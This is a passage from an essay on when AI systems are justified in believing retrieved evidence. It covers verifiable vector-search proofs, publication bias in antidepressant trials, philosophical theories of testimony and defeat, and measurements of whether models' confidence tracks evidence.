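Here the *x*ᵢ are the original entries, the *y*ᵢ are the operator's, and α is a random number. Suppose three passages are at distances 2, 5 and 7, the client wants only the nearest, and the operator wants to hide it. If he lists 5, 7 and 7, then with α = 10 the products are 8 × 5 × 3 = 120 and 5 × 3 × 3 = 45, so the check fails. If he lists 5, 2 and 7, returning 5, the products agree. But the proof also requires every returned item to be at least as close as every item left out, and 5 is further away than 2, so this list fails too. In the real system, each entry combines an item with its distance, and α is chosen from a set so large that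 a false list has almost no chance of passing.

Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, prove a more accurate kind of search called HNSW, which is standard for large collections. Its index is a graph that links each item to others near it. The search starts at a fixed item, follows links towards the question, and keeps a shortlist of the closest items found. The proof establishes that every link and vector used is in the committed index and that the search chose correctly at each step. They measured these costs on collections of image data, using a server with a 96-core processor:

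| Collection | Vectors | Numbers per vector | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT1M | 1 million | 128 | 0.80 s | 16.5 kB | 40 ms |
| BIGANN-100M | 100 million | 128 | 1.98 s | 16.5 kB | 70 ms |
| GIST1M | 1 million | 960 | 36.66 s | 75.5 kB | 1.94 s |

Proving a search over a collection a hundred times larger takes only two and a half times as long. Longer vectors, which text encoders often produce, increase the time much more, though part of the increase on GIST1M came from the wider search it also needed. When Avramov and colleagues used Atlas to retrieve text for a language model, the most accurate setting took 13.3 seconds per question. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered answer quality by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100.

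These delays would annoy chatbot users, but clients do not need a proof of every answer. If they challenge one answer in 100 at random, an operator who tampers with 500 answers has less than a 1% chance that none of those answers will be challenged. Clients would have to treat a refusal to provide a proof as a failed check, because V3DB cannot force the operator to supply one.

### What a valid proof leaves open

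With either system, an operator who must prove an answer cannot secretly drop a result, swap it for another, cut the search short or push a sponsor's page up the ranking. The operator must also commit to the index before seeing the questions, which makes it harder to tailor omissions to a particular user.

This protection depends on every client having the same, current commitment. Otherwise the operator could use a different index for each client or keep using an old one. Qiu and colleagues leave the choice of commitment to other tools, such as signed bulletins or public logs.

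Avramov and colleagues guarantee the result relative to the index, not the database, and do not prove that the index is well formed. A provider could therefore hide an unwelcome article by storing it with no incoming links. The search would never reach the article, and every proof would still succeed. Avramov and colleagues note that existing techniques can prove that the links join items that really are close together, so it should be possible to make this harder.

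V3DB's proof also doesn't cover the step that turns text into vectors. An operator could store a critical review of a sponsor with the vector of a cake recipe, so that searches about the sponsor would miss it. Even an honestly computed vector may favour one side, if the encoder places that side's style of writing closer to the question. In both cases, the proof would still confirm that the system had calculated the similarities as agreed.

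A valid proof in either system shows that the operator ran the agreed search, but that search is approximate and can still miss the nearest items. The Atlas figures above are for settings that found the true nearest item for just over 90% of queries. In its more accurate configuration, V3DB ranked the true nearest item first for only 50% of SIFT1M queries, although it placed that item in the top 100 for 96%.

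Even an exact search returns only what the client asks for. In the car-ban example, the client would have had to ask for 15 passages instead of five to recover the two opposing ones from the original top five.

Finally, no search can return evidence that nobody recorded. Fan and Geerts, in *Relative Information Completeness*, study when a database contains enough information to answer a given query. They note that much earlier work made the closed-world assumption that the database has a record of every relevant thing. A register may contain no reports of liver damage from a drug because no doctor tested the patients' livers, but under this assumption, the lack of reports would mean that the drug had caused no liver damage.

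### Who can vouch for the collection

Search results can therefore be proved complete only relative to a collection. Suppose the advocate runs ten trials and registers only the three positive ones. The server can prove that it returned every registered trial. A receiver who assumes the register includes every trial will be 92.7% confident that the treatment works, when the right figure is 3.3%. The proof might even do harm by reassuring a receiver who would otherwise have wondered about unreported trials.

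Someone other than the party running the search has to vouch for the index. Pang et al. and Zhou et al. give this role to a data owner who is separate from the server and whom users trust. In Atlas, the provider controls both the index and the search, so its commitment shows only that it has not changed the index since committing to it.

For drug trials, an independent registrar could vouch that each trial was registered before anyone knew its result. The advocate could then no longer use the results to choose which trials to register, and anyone could see which registered trials had no reported result. An ethics committee could also vouch that every trial it approved is in the register.

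It is harder to find anyone who could vouch that a collection of passages about banning cars is complete, because nobody has a list of all the arguments. A librarian could at least state the rule for admitting documents and confirm that it did not depend on which side a document took, but the receiver would still have to decide whether to believe the librarian.

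## Counterevidence that exists but never arrives

Between 1987 and 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 12 antidepressants. A doctor or an AI system that later searched the medical journals could have found reports of 51 trials of these drugs, 48 of them positive. The FDA knew of 74 trials and judged only 38 of them positive.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, could compare the two records because a company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application. It must specify its methods in advance, then report the results that those methods give. Here is what became of the 74 trials:

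| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials looked positive (48 of 51). By the FDA's judgement, 51% were (38 of 74).

### Missing trials and flattering reports

The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive, or 73%. Omitting the unpublished trials therefore raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, and favourable reporting raised it further to 94%.

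The exaggeration of the drugs' effect can be split in the same way. Researchers measure the effect as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. It was 0.31 across all the trials, 0.37 in the FDA's data on the published ones, and 0.41 in the journals. So the unpublished trials account for about 0.06 of the exaggeration, and the way journals reported the others accounts for about 0.04. An AI system that read only the journals would be right that the drugs beat placebo on average, but would overestimate by how much.

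Favourable reporting of a disappointing result is called spin. All 11 of the trials that the journals wrongly presented as positive had missed their main goal, and the articles presented a better result as if it had been the goal. Nine of the articles left out the original main result. Every number in such an article may be correct. Readers need the trial's original plan to detect the spin, and if a trial was never published, they first need to learn that it took place.

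*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* adds 31 trials of newer drugs. Of 52 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 27 were unpublished and ten became positive through omitted or switched outcomes. In a subtler kind of spin, the article abstracts for another five still concluded that the treatment worked. An AI system that reads abstracts would have got the right impression of only the remaining ten.

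This could have happened without anyone planning it. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the results or journals had rejected them.

Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four drugs approved from 2008 to 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials. They also accurately reported seven of the 15 trials that were not positive, compared with about one in ten such trials of the older drugs. Six others were unpublished, and the last two appeared only in a joint article, which pooled their results and changed the planned method of handling patients who dropped out. The abstract gave the significant result this produced, while the separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section.

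The journals still exaggerated the newer drugs' effect, reporting an effect size of 0.29 instead of 0.24, but by half as much as before. The exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They think rules from 2005 and 2007 on registering trials and reporting results probably helped a great deal, although bad publicity might have had a similar effect.

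### Whether automated reviewers correct for missing studies

Missing trials can be hard to detect from the published ones. The usual tool is a funnel plot, which sets each trial's effect against its precision. Small trials scatter widely, so if the disappointing ones are missing, one side of the plot looks thin. But *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no visible asymmetry in the plots for any of the 12 older drugs. One likely reason is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153. Turner and colleagues noted in 2008 that no known test could reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

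Automated systems have the same difficulty. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a program that updates a statistical summary of experiments on human–AI collaboration as new papers appear. In its October 2026 run, one check found that smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI assistance, which may be a sign of missing studies. A second check, which estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in, added none, so the program had no basis for a correction and its estimate stayed the same.

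Spin in trial abstracts also influences language models. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) compared how favourably models judged treatments after reading abstracts with and without spin. All but one were more susceptible to spin than the study's reference level, and the models' simplified summaries tended to repeat it. The models tested are now old.

Direct tests of whether AI reviewers allow for studies they cannot see are hard to find. *Leveraging AI for Meta‐Analysis* reports that there has been little research on using language models to assess publication bias. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that systems that generate and test hypotheses could amplify the literature's bias toward positive results by a factor of 2.18. This figure is the product of three assumed multipliers (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2), one each for retrieval, writing and automated review, and was not measured in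 a working system.

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, proposes an experiment but has not run it. A model would see only what was known at the start of each of 200 to 500 completed trials and estimate the trial's chance of success. If the model had picked up the literature's bias, it would overestimate the chances of the trials that failed. The trials would need to have finished after the model's training, since it might otherwise remember their results. The antidepressant data would make a poor test because the exaggeration in it is famous, so a model might remember that too.

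The most reliable remedy is to commit to publishing a study before there are any results to select, as some journals do with a format called Registered Reports. Lee cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results but only 44% of Registered Reports did. Some of that difference may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

### Tom and the newspaper

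The evidence missing from the antidepressant literature would have corrected a mistake its readers held, but the philosopher Gilbert Harman devised a case in which the missing evidence is itself false. Madison's *On Social Defeat* quotes the 1968 version. Tom enters a room where people are talking excitedly, but he cannot understand them. He reads in the morning paper that a civil-rights leader has been assassinated. The report is true, and Tom believes it. To prevent racial violence, however, even eyewitnesses have denied the killing and claimed that the bullets hit someone else. Everyone else in the room has heard the denials and does not know what to believe.

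Harman thinks Tom does not know that the leader is dead. It seems odd for Tom to be the only person in the room who knows, just because he missed what everyone else heard. If he could follow the conversation, he would have to doubt the paper too.

Madison is inclined to say that Tom does know. He distinguishes two kinds of luck. A birdwatcher who happens to look up as an eagle passes is lucky to have her evidence, but she still knows that she saw an eagle. Luck does prevent knowledge when a belief, given how the person formed it, could easily have been false. Tom was lucky to see the paper before he heard the denials, but the paper got the story from a reliable source and printed it accurately.

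Someone who still feels that Tom lacks knowledge can describe his method more broadly. Believing this newspaper report could not easily have misled him, but trusting whatever respectable news source he came across could easily have led him to believe a false denial. Philosophers have no agreed rule for choosing between such descriptions.

For an AI system, the broader description often seems more natural. A developer whose program answers from the first reputable article it finds will run it thousands of times, and wants to know how often that procedure goes wrong. On the day of the assassination, the program would have given some users the truth and others the denial, depending on which article it found first.

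Harman's verdict is about knowledge, so it doesn't imply that Tom's belief is unjustified. In a later version of the story, Harman describes the reader as having a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge.

### Evidence one should have had

In another of Harman's cases, the missing evidence is easier to get. Your friend Donald told you he would spend the summer in Italy, and you saw him off at the airport. He is in Italy, but as a trick he has arranged for someone to send you letters from San Francisco saying that he has moved there. Two of them are in your unopened post. Harman thinks that you no longer know where Donald is, because you could so easily read the letters.

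John Pollock replied that how easily you could find the trick letter cannot be what matters, because it would be just as easy to find under your doormat but would not threaten your knowledge there. He argued that society expects people to know what is in their post, but not to look under their doormats.

Sanford Goldberg applies a similar idea to justification. *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had* (Benton, 2016) sets out his principle that a belief can be no more justified than the person's actual evidence makes it, or than it would be if the person also had the evidence they should have had and responded to it rationally.

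The travel assistant read the timetable for the 8:15 train but never fetched the cancellation notice. If 3% of trains are cancelled, the timetable supports 97% confidence that the train will run. The notice would have reduced this to perhaps 1%. If the assistant should have fetched the notice, its belief was unjustified from the start by Goldberg's principle.

The principle prevents people from protecting a belief by ignoring the evidence against it. In an example from Hilary Kornblith, a vain young physicist presents a paper and pays no attention when a senior colleague raises a devastating objection. If only the evidence in his head counted, his belief would remain just as justified because he refused to listen. An AI agent's belief would likewise remain justified if the agent never ran a search likely to turn up evidence against it.

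Benton objects that the principle makes justification depend on evidence that the person never acquired. If the assistant finally reads the notice, its justification for expecting the train should fall then, but according to the principle it had already fallen. Goldberg could answer that it falls partly before the assistant reads the notice and partly after, but Benton thinks he would then have to explain how much it falls at each point. Goldberg also accepts that unseen evidence can defeat a belief even if the person had good reason to expect that evidence to be favourable.

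Benton also suspects a circularity. He imagines sitting in a pub with Blake when a friend texts him that Blake is in the park. Even if Benton ought to have read the text, leaving it unread does not weaken his justification for believing that Blake is in the pub, because he already knows that Blake is there. The text might matter if his only evidence were a note from Blake saying he was on his way to the pub. So whether unseen evidence defeats a belief seems to depend on what the person knows, but defeat was supposed to help explain what a person knows.

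The pub example probably doesn't refute Goldberg's principle. The principle concerns what a rational person would believe after reading the message, and someone who can see Blake across the table would hardly change their mind. The strength of their evidence explains this without any appeal to knowledge.

The objection about timing is harder to answer. It may be better to ask separately what the assistant's evidence supported and whether the assistant had searched enough to rely on it. The timetable supported 97% confidence, but the assistant was wrong to buy the ticket on that basis when it could have checked the cancellation page with one query.

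### Whether other people's expectations matter

Goldberg thinks that what people should have known depends on what others are entitled to expect of them. A nursery worker should know where the children are, even if one has wandered off on an outing and the worker has no way to find out where. He argues that people must be able to hold one another to such expectations because they rely on one another for so much information. Someone who lacks evidence they should have had exposes everyone who relies on them to a greater risk of error.

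Madison replies that a reasonable expectation can be mistaken. If a trustworthy local tells me that you grew up in this town, I am entitled to expect you to know its best restaurants. But if you actually moved here yesterday, there is no sense in which you ought to know them. Benton gives the example of a professor who always returns her journal reviews within a week. Editors come to expect this, but she breaks no rule if a review takes longer.

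Madison also thinks ordinary faults explain the convincing cases. In one of Goldberg's examples, Rodriguez skims a shopping list from his partner Yang and misses some items. He should have known what was on it, but this would be just as true if he had written the list for himself. He failed because he was careless with a list meant to tell him what to buy.

Madison's approach seems safer for AI systems, because people's expectations of them are unsettled and companies can influence them. If expectations alone set the standard, a company could make its assistant's beliefs justified by adding a disclaimer that it does not check for cancellations. The purpose of the task is a steadier standard. A passenger buys a ticket to travel, so an assistant that buys one should find out whether the train is running. Expectations still matter when they help define the task, as when a hospital adopts a program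 to check for dangerous drug combinations.

### "If that were true, I would have heard"

Sometimes a person doesn't need to look, because the news would have reached them anyway. In an example from *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, Victoria, who works in Manhattan, overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She dismisses this because she would have heard about it by now. Goldberg calls such a belief coverage-supported, and gives five conditions that make it reliable enough for knowledge:

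- *Source existence.* Some person or organisation tends to report on matters of this kind.
- *Reliable coverage.* That source reliably uncovers and publishes such facts.
- *Sufficient interval.* Enough time has passed for the source to discover the fact and report it.
- *Silence.* The believer has not come across any such report.
- *Receptivity.* The believer would have come across a report if the source had made one.

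Victoria can be justified even if one of these conditions briefly fails, such as when her newspapers cannot publish for an hour. But she needs to be sensitive to whether the news system normally makes the conditions likely to hold.

People often overestimate how much the news covers. In the same work, Jim, a white factory worker in Detroit in the 1980s, hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks his newspaper would have reported it, but his newspaper does not reliably cover such stops. Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen because he thought he would have heard about it.

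Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, notes that minor or obscure changes may never make the news. For example, a lack of media coverage alone is not a good reason to dismiss a slightly revised estimate of climate warming. He adds that relying on coverage may seem the same to a person whether or not they are right to rely on it.

The five conditions combine into a single number, *c*, the probability that the believer would have received a report if the claim were true. If *H* is the claim and nobody issues false reports, Bayes' theorem gives

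P(*H* | silence) = P(*H*) × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *c* × P(*H*)).

Silence nearly refutes the claim when *c* is close to 1, but is almost no evidence against it when *c* is close to 0. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, defend a similar conclusion, that absence of evidence is evidence of absence when coverage is good enough.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company ran one more antidepressant trial that failed, and a perfect search of the journals finds no report of a failure. For the older drugs, the journals accurately reported only three of the 36 disappointing trials, so the reader's estimate should fall only to 48%. For the newer drugs, they accurately reported seven of 15, so the estimate should fall to 35%.

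### What silence tells an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent has to make this judgement using what it learned in training and a search tool limited to a few queries. A source exists, since the FDA reviews the trials behind an application. But if the agent searches only journals, the reliable-coverage condition fails, and searching the journals more thoroughly cannot fix that.

The model's training data cannot include the results of a trial that reported after the training cutoff, however famous those results became. The data may also contain little about results from just before the cutoff, because few people had written about them yet. If the agent recalls nothing about a recent trial, it should treat that absence as no evidence either way and use the search tool.

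An empty result is ambiguous because a tool can return nothing for many reasons. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited tools that connect agents to scientific databases. When a trial on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov has no results, the website states "No Results Posted", but the agent's tool reported success and returned an empty list of outcomes. This hides from the agent that no results were posted, which should make it suspicious. In another case, an agent had to find studies that had violated section 801 of the FDA's 2007 reporting law. It searched for the whole phrase "FDAAA 801 violations" instead of the term the database uses and got an empty response. An agent that trusted this response would conclude that every study had complied.

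An AI agent's receptivity to counterevidence depends on what it can access. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. A systematic search had already identified 102. The best tool found 42 of them, and all five together found 57. A university library login raised the number found by the coding agent Codex from 42 to 82, and by Claude Code from 15 to 79. Payment was not the only barrier. One society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so without the login it found none of the society's 11 articles, although these are free to read after a year.

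A search that finds no counterevidence is weaker evidence that none exists when the agent has no login. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an article against the agent's conclusion exists, and that it is as easy to find as the average article in this test. If Claude Code searches and finds nothing, that probability falls only to 46% without a login but to 18% with one, even though the agent sees the same empty result in both cases.

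### Where to look and when to stop

An agent with a limited budget should search first where counterevidence would be if its conclusion were wrong. For a train, that is the cancellation page, and for a drug, the trial register. The agent can list the registered trials, cross off those with published results and count the rest. This is roughly how Turner and colleagues found that 23 of the 74 trials were unpublished. The agent could then tell the user that nearly a third of the trials have no published results, which is more useful than a confident summary of the published ones.

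The wording of a query also affects what an agent finds. Chauhan warns that a query stating a hypothesis tends to be closer in wording to abstracts that support the hypothesis than to records of failure, so the agent should also search for failures directly. It can test its search by looking for a few items it already knows exist. If it can't find those, it shouldn't conclude much from failing to find anything else.

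Requiring the agent to search until nothing is missing would be a mistake, because no agent could tell when it had met that standard. Even a proof of completeness covers only a stated collection. People could not meet the standard either. To compare trials of the older antidepressants with what the journals had published, Turner and colleagues needed paper copies of FDA reviews that other colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and sent certified letters to the companies. If justification required this much, hardly any doctor would have had a justified belief about any drug.

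More searching doesn't always bring an agent closer to the truth. If Tom had asked the people around him, he would have heard the false denials and become less confident in a true belief. Losing confidence would still have been reasonable, because he had no way to know the denials were false.

A more workable standard compares the cost of another search with the harm it might prevent. Suppose that 3% of trains are cancelled and that missing the 8:15 would cost the passenger £200. Without any check, the expected loss is £6, so spending a penny to query the cancellation page is clearly worthwhile. If the page lists 95% of cancellations and does not mention the 8:15, the chance that the train is cancelled falls to about 0.15% and the expected loss to 31 pence. Phoning the station would cost £2 of someone's time, so the assistant can stop checking and buy the ticket. If missing the train would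 cost £20,000, the expected loss after the query would be about £31, and the assistant should make the call.

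## What justification would mean for an AI system

A rule for when to stop searching doesn't settle what entitles an AI system to believe what it finds. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. Their main theories can be applied to three beliefs that an AI system might form from authentic documents.

An AI system can form an unjustified belief from data that nobody has tampered with. From a feed of true posts, it could conclude that Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack, even though none of the posts said so. It could conclude that a car ban would benefit a city because five passages say so, when a campaign group supplied all five. It could also believe that certain antidepressants work as well as the journals report, when many of the disappointing trials went unpublished.

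### Reasons to trust a source

David Hume held that we should rely on testimony only because we have observed that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call his successors reductionists because they reduce the justification for believing a speaker to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states their principle that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable and no undefeated defeater. These reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony.

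That last requirement is demanding even for people. To check what Alice says, you may have to ask Bill, and to check what Bill says, you may have to ask Carly. Local reductionists such as Elizabeth Fricker therefore require only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. You have such reasons if a friend has often told you about his new pets and you have visited each time and seen them.

A language model can't check a document by observing what it describes, though it can redo a calculation or run a program. Almost everything it has learned about which sources are reliable came from text that people wrote, so on a strict reading of the principle, testimony could justify very few of its beliefs.

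An AI system might also treat a source's agreement with itself as evidence that the source is accurate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts this as a correct reading. She eventually decides that the gauge is accurate, though she has never checked the tank. An AI system would make the same mistake if it judged a newspaper accurate because the reports agreed with beliefs it had acquired from that newspaper.

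A looser reductionism, which lets a system rely on what others say about a source's record, is more practical, but a source can have a good record of accuracy without having one of selecting evidence fairly. Fricker wants hearers to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness, and the campaign group may show none. If every fact it has published is correct, that record is an excellent reason to believe the next fact it publishes, but not to think that its five passages represent the evidence fairly. A reductionist should therefore want separate reasons for trusting the statements and for trusting the selection, and in the car-ban case the system has reasons only for trusting the statements.

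### Trust by default

Thomas Reid rejected Hume's view that trust in testimony comes from experience. If it did, he argued, trust would be weakest in children, but children trust the most and experience later restrains them. His successors, the non-reductionists, include Tony Coady and Tyler Burge. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) sets out Burge's Acceptance Principle, which says that a person is entitled to accept any intelligible proposition that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. The principle fits ordinary cases well. For example, a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing nothing about the stranger.

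Of all these theories, data integrity matters most under default acceptance. A reductionist needs a signature mainly to look up the signer's record. The Acceptance Principle requires no record, so the remaining worry is that somebody changed the statement in transit. Once the hash and signature rule that out, the system is entitled to believe what it reads until it has a reason not to.

Even so, the principle covers only what somebody presents as true. A speaker can do this without words, as when someone nods to tell you that there is coffee in the kitchen. But the posts appeared to come from separate accounts, and none of them conveyed, in words or otherwise, that Merabet was the first victim.

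The car ban is more troublesome, because all five passages do present the conclusion as true. On Burge's view, as Graham explains it, a hearer can remain entitled to believe a source despite an unnoticed problem with it. The hearer's ability to understand and accept testimony must be working properly now, and it must be reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which it developed. Someone who unknowingly ends up among habitual liars is outside normal conditions but is still entitled to believe them. By the same reasoning, a system that reads a flooded database without noticing the problem is still entitled to its conclusion. The campaign group can then give any number of systems a justified belief in the ban by adding enough passages.

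Burge's defenders can accept this, since justified beliefs may be false and a skillfully deceived reader may have done nothing wrong. But a city council deciding whether to act on the system's advice needs to know more than whether the system was blameless.

It is also unclear what normal conditions would be for a language model. If they are the conditions of its training, the model's entitlement depends on whether the training text was reliably true. Burge argues that the nature of reason itself supports trust in intelligible assertions. Graham thinks this argument fails, and if he is right, the reliability of any collection of text has to be investigated.

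Some non-reductionists, such as Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, also require hearers to be on the lookout for defeaters, so that they would notice one if it were there. A model that gives in to almost every objection, as Llama 3.3 70B did when Basta and colleagues tested it, would fail this requirement even when the user was right.

Reid compared testimony to perception, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Audi points out that a speaker has to select what to attend to and can mislead in doing so, whereas nothing comparable happens when we see a tree. Publication bias is a form of selection, so a system that has read about it already has a reason to doubt the published size of the antidepressants' effect and can't trust it by default.

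### A condition on the speaker

Jennifer Lackey combines the two approaches. *Social epistemology* lists three conditions she considers necessary for a hearer to be justified in believing something because a speaker said it. The hearer must base the belief on the content of the speaker's testimony, the testimony must be reliable or otherwise conducive to truth, and the hearer must have appropriate positive reasons for accepting it.

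Faulkner (2009), in *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*, recounts the example that motivates Lackey's condition on the speaker. Fred knows that Helen is trustworthy, and Helen tells him that Pauline is reliable about birds, so he believes what Pauline says about an albatross. But Pauline has no idea what she is talking about. Lackey denies that Fred is justified because his reasons, though good, led him to accept unreliable testimony.

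An AI system that trusts a respected search engine may be in Fred's position. The search engine ranks the campaign group's pages first, and the group would have recommended the ban whatever the evidence showed. On Lackey's view, the system's belief about the ban is unjustified, even if it was sensible to trust the search engine.

A drawback of Lackey's condition is that it makes justification depend on facts the system cannot see. Suppose another system receives the same five passages from a database that nobody flooded, and their authors would have opposed the ban if the evidence had gone the other way. Of the two systems, only the second might be justified, though neither can tell which one it is. Critics of a related theory find such verdicts hard to believe. If Rebecca tells you that one road is congested and Umar tells you that another is clear, and you have no reason to trust either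 more, it seems odd that you are justified in believing only Rebecca because she happens to be the reliable one. Lackey's condition is still helpful for auditing, because an auditor can often inspect the database even when the system can't.

Faulkner objects that Lackey's theory is a sophisticated form of reductionism. One of Lackey's cases is Bertha, who mistakes each kind of animal for another but also lies about what she thinks she saw. Her lies cancel out her mistakes, so her statements are reliably true. Faulkner agrees that we could learn from Bertha, but only as we learn from a thermometer, by having evidence that her statements are accurate. Whoever is right, Lackey's focus on statements suits AI systems, which often have to learn from databases and instruments that have no beliefs.

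### Which process has to be reliable

According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Careful perception and memory usually do, unlike guesswork and wishful thinking. When a belief is inferred from other beliefs, Goldman adds that those beliefs must be justified and that the type of inference must usually lead from truths to truths. The system may have been right to accept each post, but its belief about Merabet fails the second condition because appearing early in a story is a poor guide to who died first.

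Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raise the theory's best-known difficulty. Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that produces her belief that it is a maple belongs to several types, including vision, classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the windowpane). These types differ widely in reliability. Until reliabilists specify which type counts, their theory cannot determine whether Smith's belief, or any other, is justified.

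The belief about the car ban belongs to two such types: accepting authenticated text, and accepting authenticated text that an interested party chose. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions from authenticated documents. For 950 of them, nobody has interfered with the selection, and the system is right 90% of the time. For the other 50, an interested party has flooded the database, and the system is right 40% of the time. The first type is then 87.5% reliable, and the second is 40% reliable.

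James Beebe proposes dividing a process into narrower types for as long as the division makes a statistical difference. This gives the intuitively right result, because it separates the flooded databases from the others. His critics reply that the dividing may continue until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones, in which case "reliable" just means "true". Jack Lyons instead classifies processes by the information processing in the believer's mind and the factors that affect it. On that approach, reading a flooded database and reading any other probably count as the same type of process, since flooding changes the system's input but not how the system processes it.

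Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, discusses people who believe what an AI system tells them, but his argument also applies to a system that believes what it reads. He describes a vision model that recognised a motor scooter perfectly in its usual position but called it a parachute during a wheelie. The model misclassified 97% of all possible poses of the vehicles in that test. Yet someone who uses such a model only on ordinary pictures can surely get justified beliefs from it. Buijsman concludes that we should measure reliability over inputs similar to the actual one, with the range depending on what the belief is about.

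His proposal explains the antidepressant case. Averaging the published trials was a good way to find out whether the drugs worked at all but a poor way to find out how well they worked, so the same process can justify one belief and not the other. The proposal also suggests testing a system that is about to answer from five agreeing passages by measuring its accuracy on other contested questions where the passages all agreed, including some where an interested party had arranged the agreement.

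Conee and Feldman would want a principled account of what counts as similar, and they consider the prospects of any solution "worse than bleak". Engineers have an easier task than philosophers because they can measure several processes instead of finding the one that matters. They can then report each figure with a description of the cases it covers.

The table applies the four theories to the three beliefs. These verdicts are inferences from the principles, since the philosophers were writing about people.

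| Theory | Merabet died first | The ban would benefit the city | The drugs work as well as the journals report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Unjustified | Unjustified without reasons to think the selection fair | Unjustified without reasons to think the published trials representative |
| Non-reductionism | Unjustified | Justified until the system has a reason for doubt | Unjustified if the system knows about publication bias |
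| Lackey's hybrid view | Unjustified | Unjustified, because the source would favour the ban anyway | Unjustified, because the journals exaggerate |
| Reliabilism | Unjustified | Depends on how we describe the process | Probably unjustified, though the belief that the drugs work is justified |

The theories agree about the rumour because the system added a step that the posts cannot support, however much we trust them. They disagree most about the car ban, where the sources stated the conclusion and the only fault was in how those sources were selected.

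### Whether justification applies to machines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) would reject the whole table. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that language models are not epistemic agents and form no beliefs. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which each step depends on probabilities learned from text. The same procedure produces true and false continuations, and no part of it checks claims against the world. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, and search tools supply outside documents, but on this view neither adds a way to check claims. They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and users feel they know something that no one has judged.

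If they are right, a model's belief about the car ban may be accurate but cannot be justified, just as a thermometer can give an accurate reading without being entitled to it.

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models can have something close to reliabilist justification, because they reliably pass on information that people established earlier. But they lack reflective justification, which requires an agent to understand why a claim counts as true or, failing that, to evaluate its sources consistently. Reliabilists face a similar worry about people. In an example by Laurence BonJour, Norman is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. When his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, his belief still seems unjustified. A model is in a similar position when it gives a correct answer from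 training but cannot identify the answer's source.

On the functional view, justification depends on what a system does. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind and Google Research, leaves open whether AI systems truly form justified beliefs. It cites Goldman for the idea that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

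Even if a model generates text by a random walk, the probabilities at each step depend on everything in the prompt, including any evidence, so they could in principle rise and fall as the evidence requires. Somebody could likewise describe a person's judgement as a series of neurons firing, without mentioning evidence, even if the person had weighed the evidence well. Researchers can measure whether a model's confidence follows the quality of its evidence.

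### Whether confidence follows the evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, made such measurements on two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They asked questions with different kinds of evidence attached and had the models state their confidence. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

| Evidence supplied | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
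| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| The original supporting text | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of its sentences | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| The original plus contradictions of half its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Contradictions only | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Text about a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

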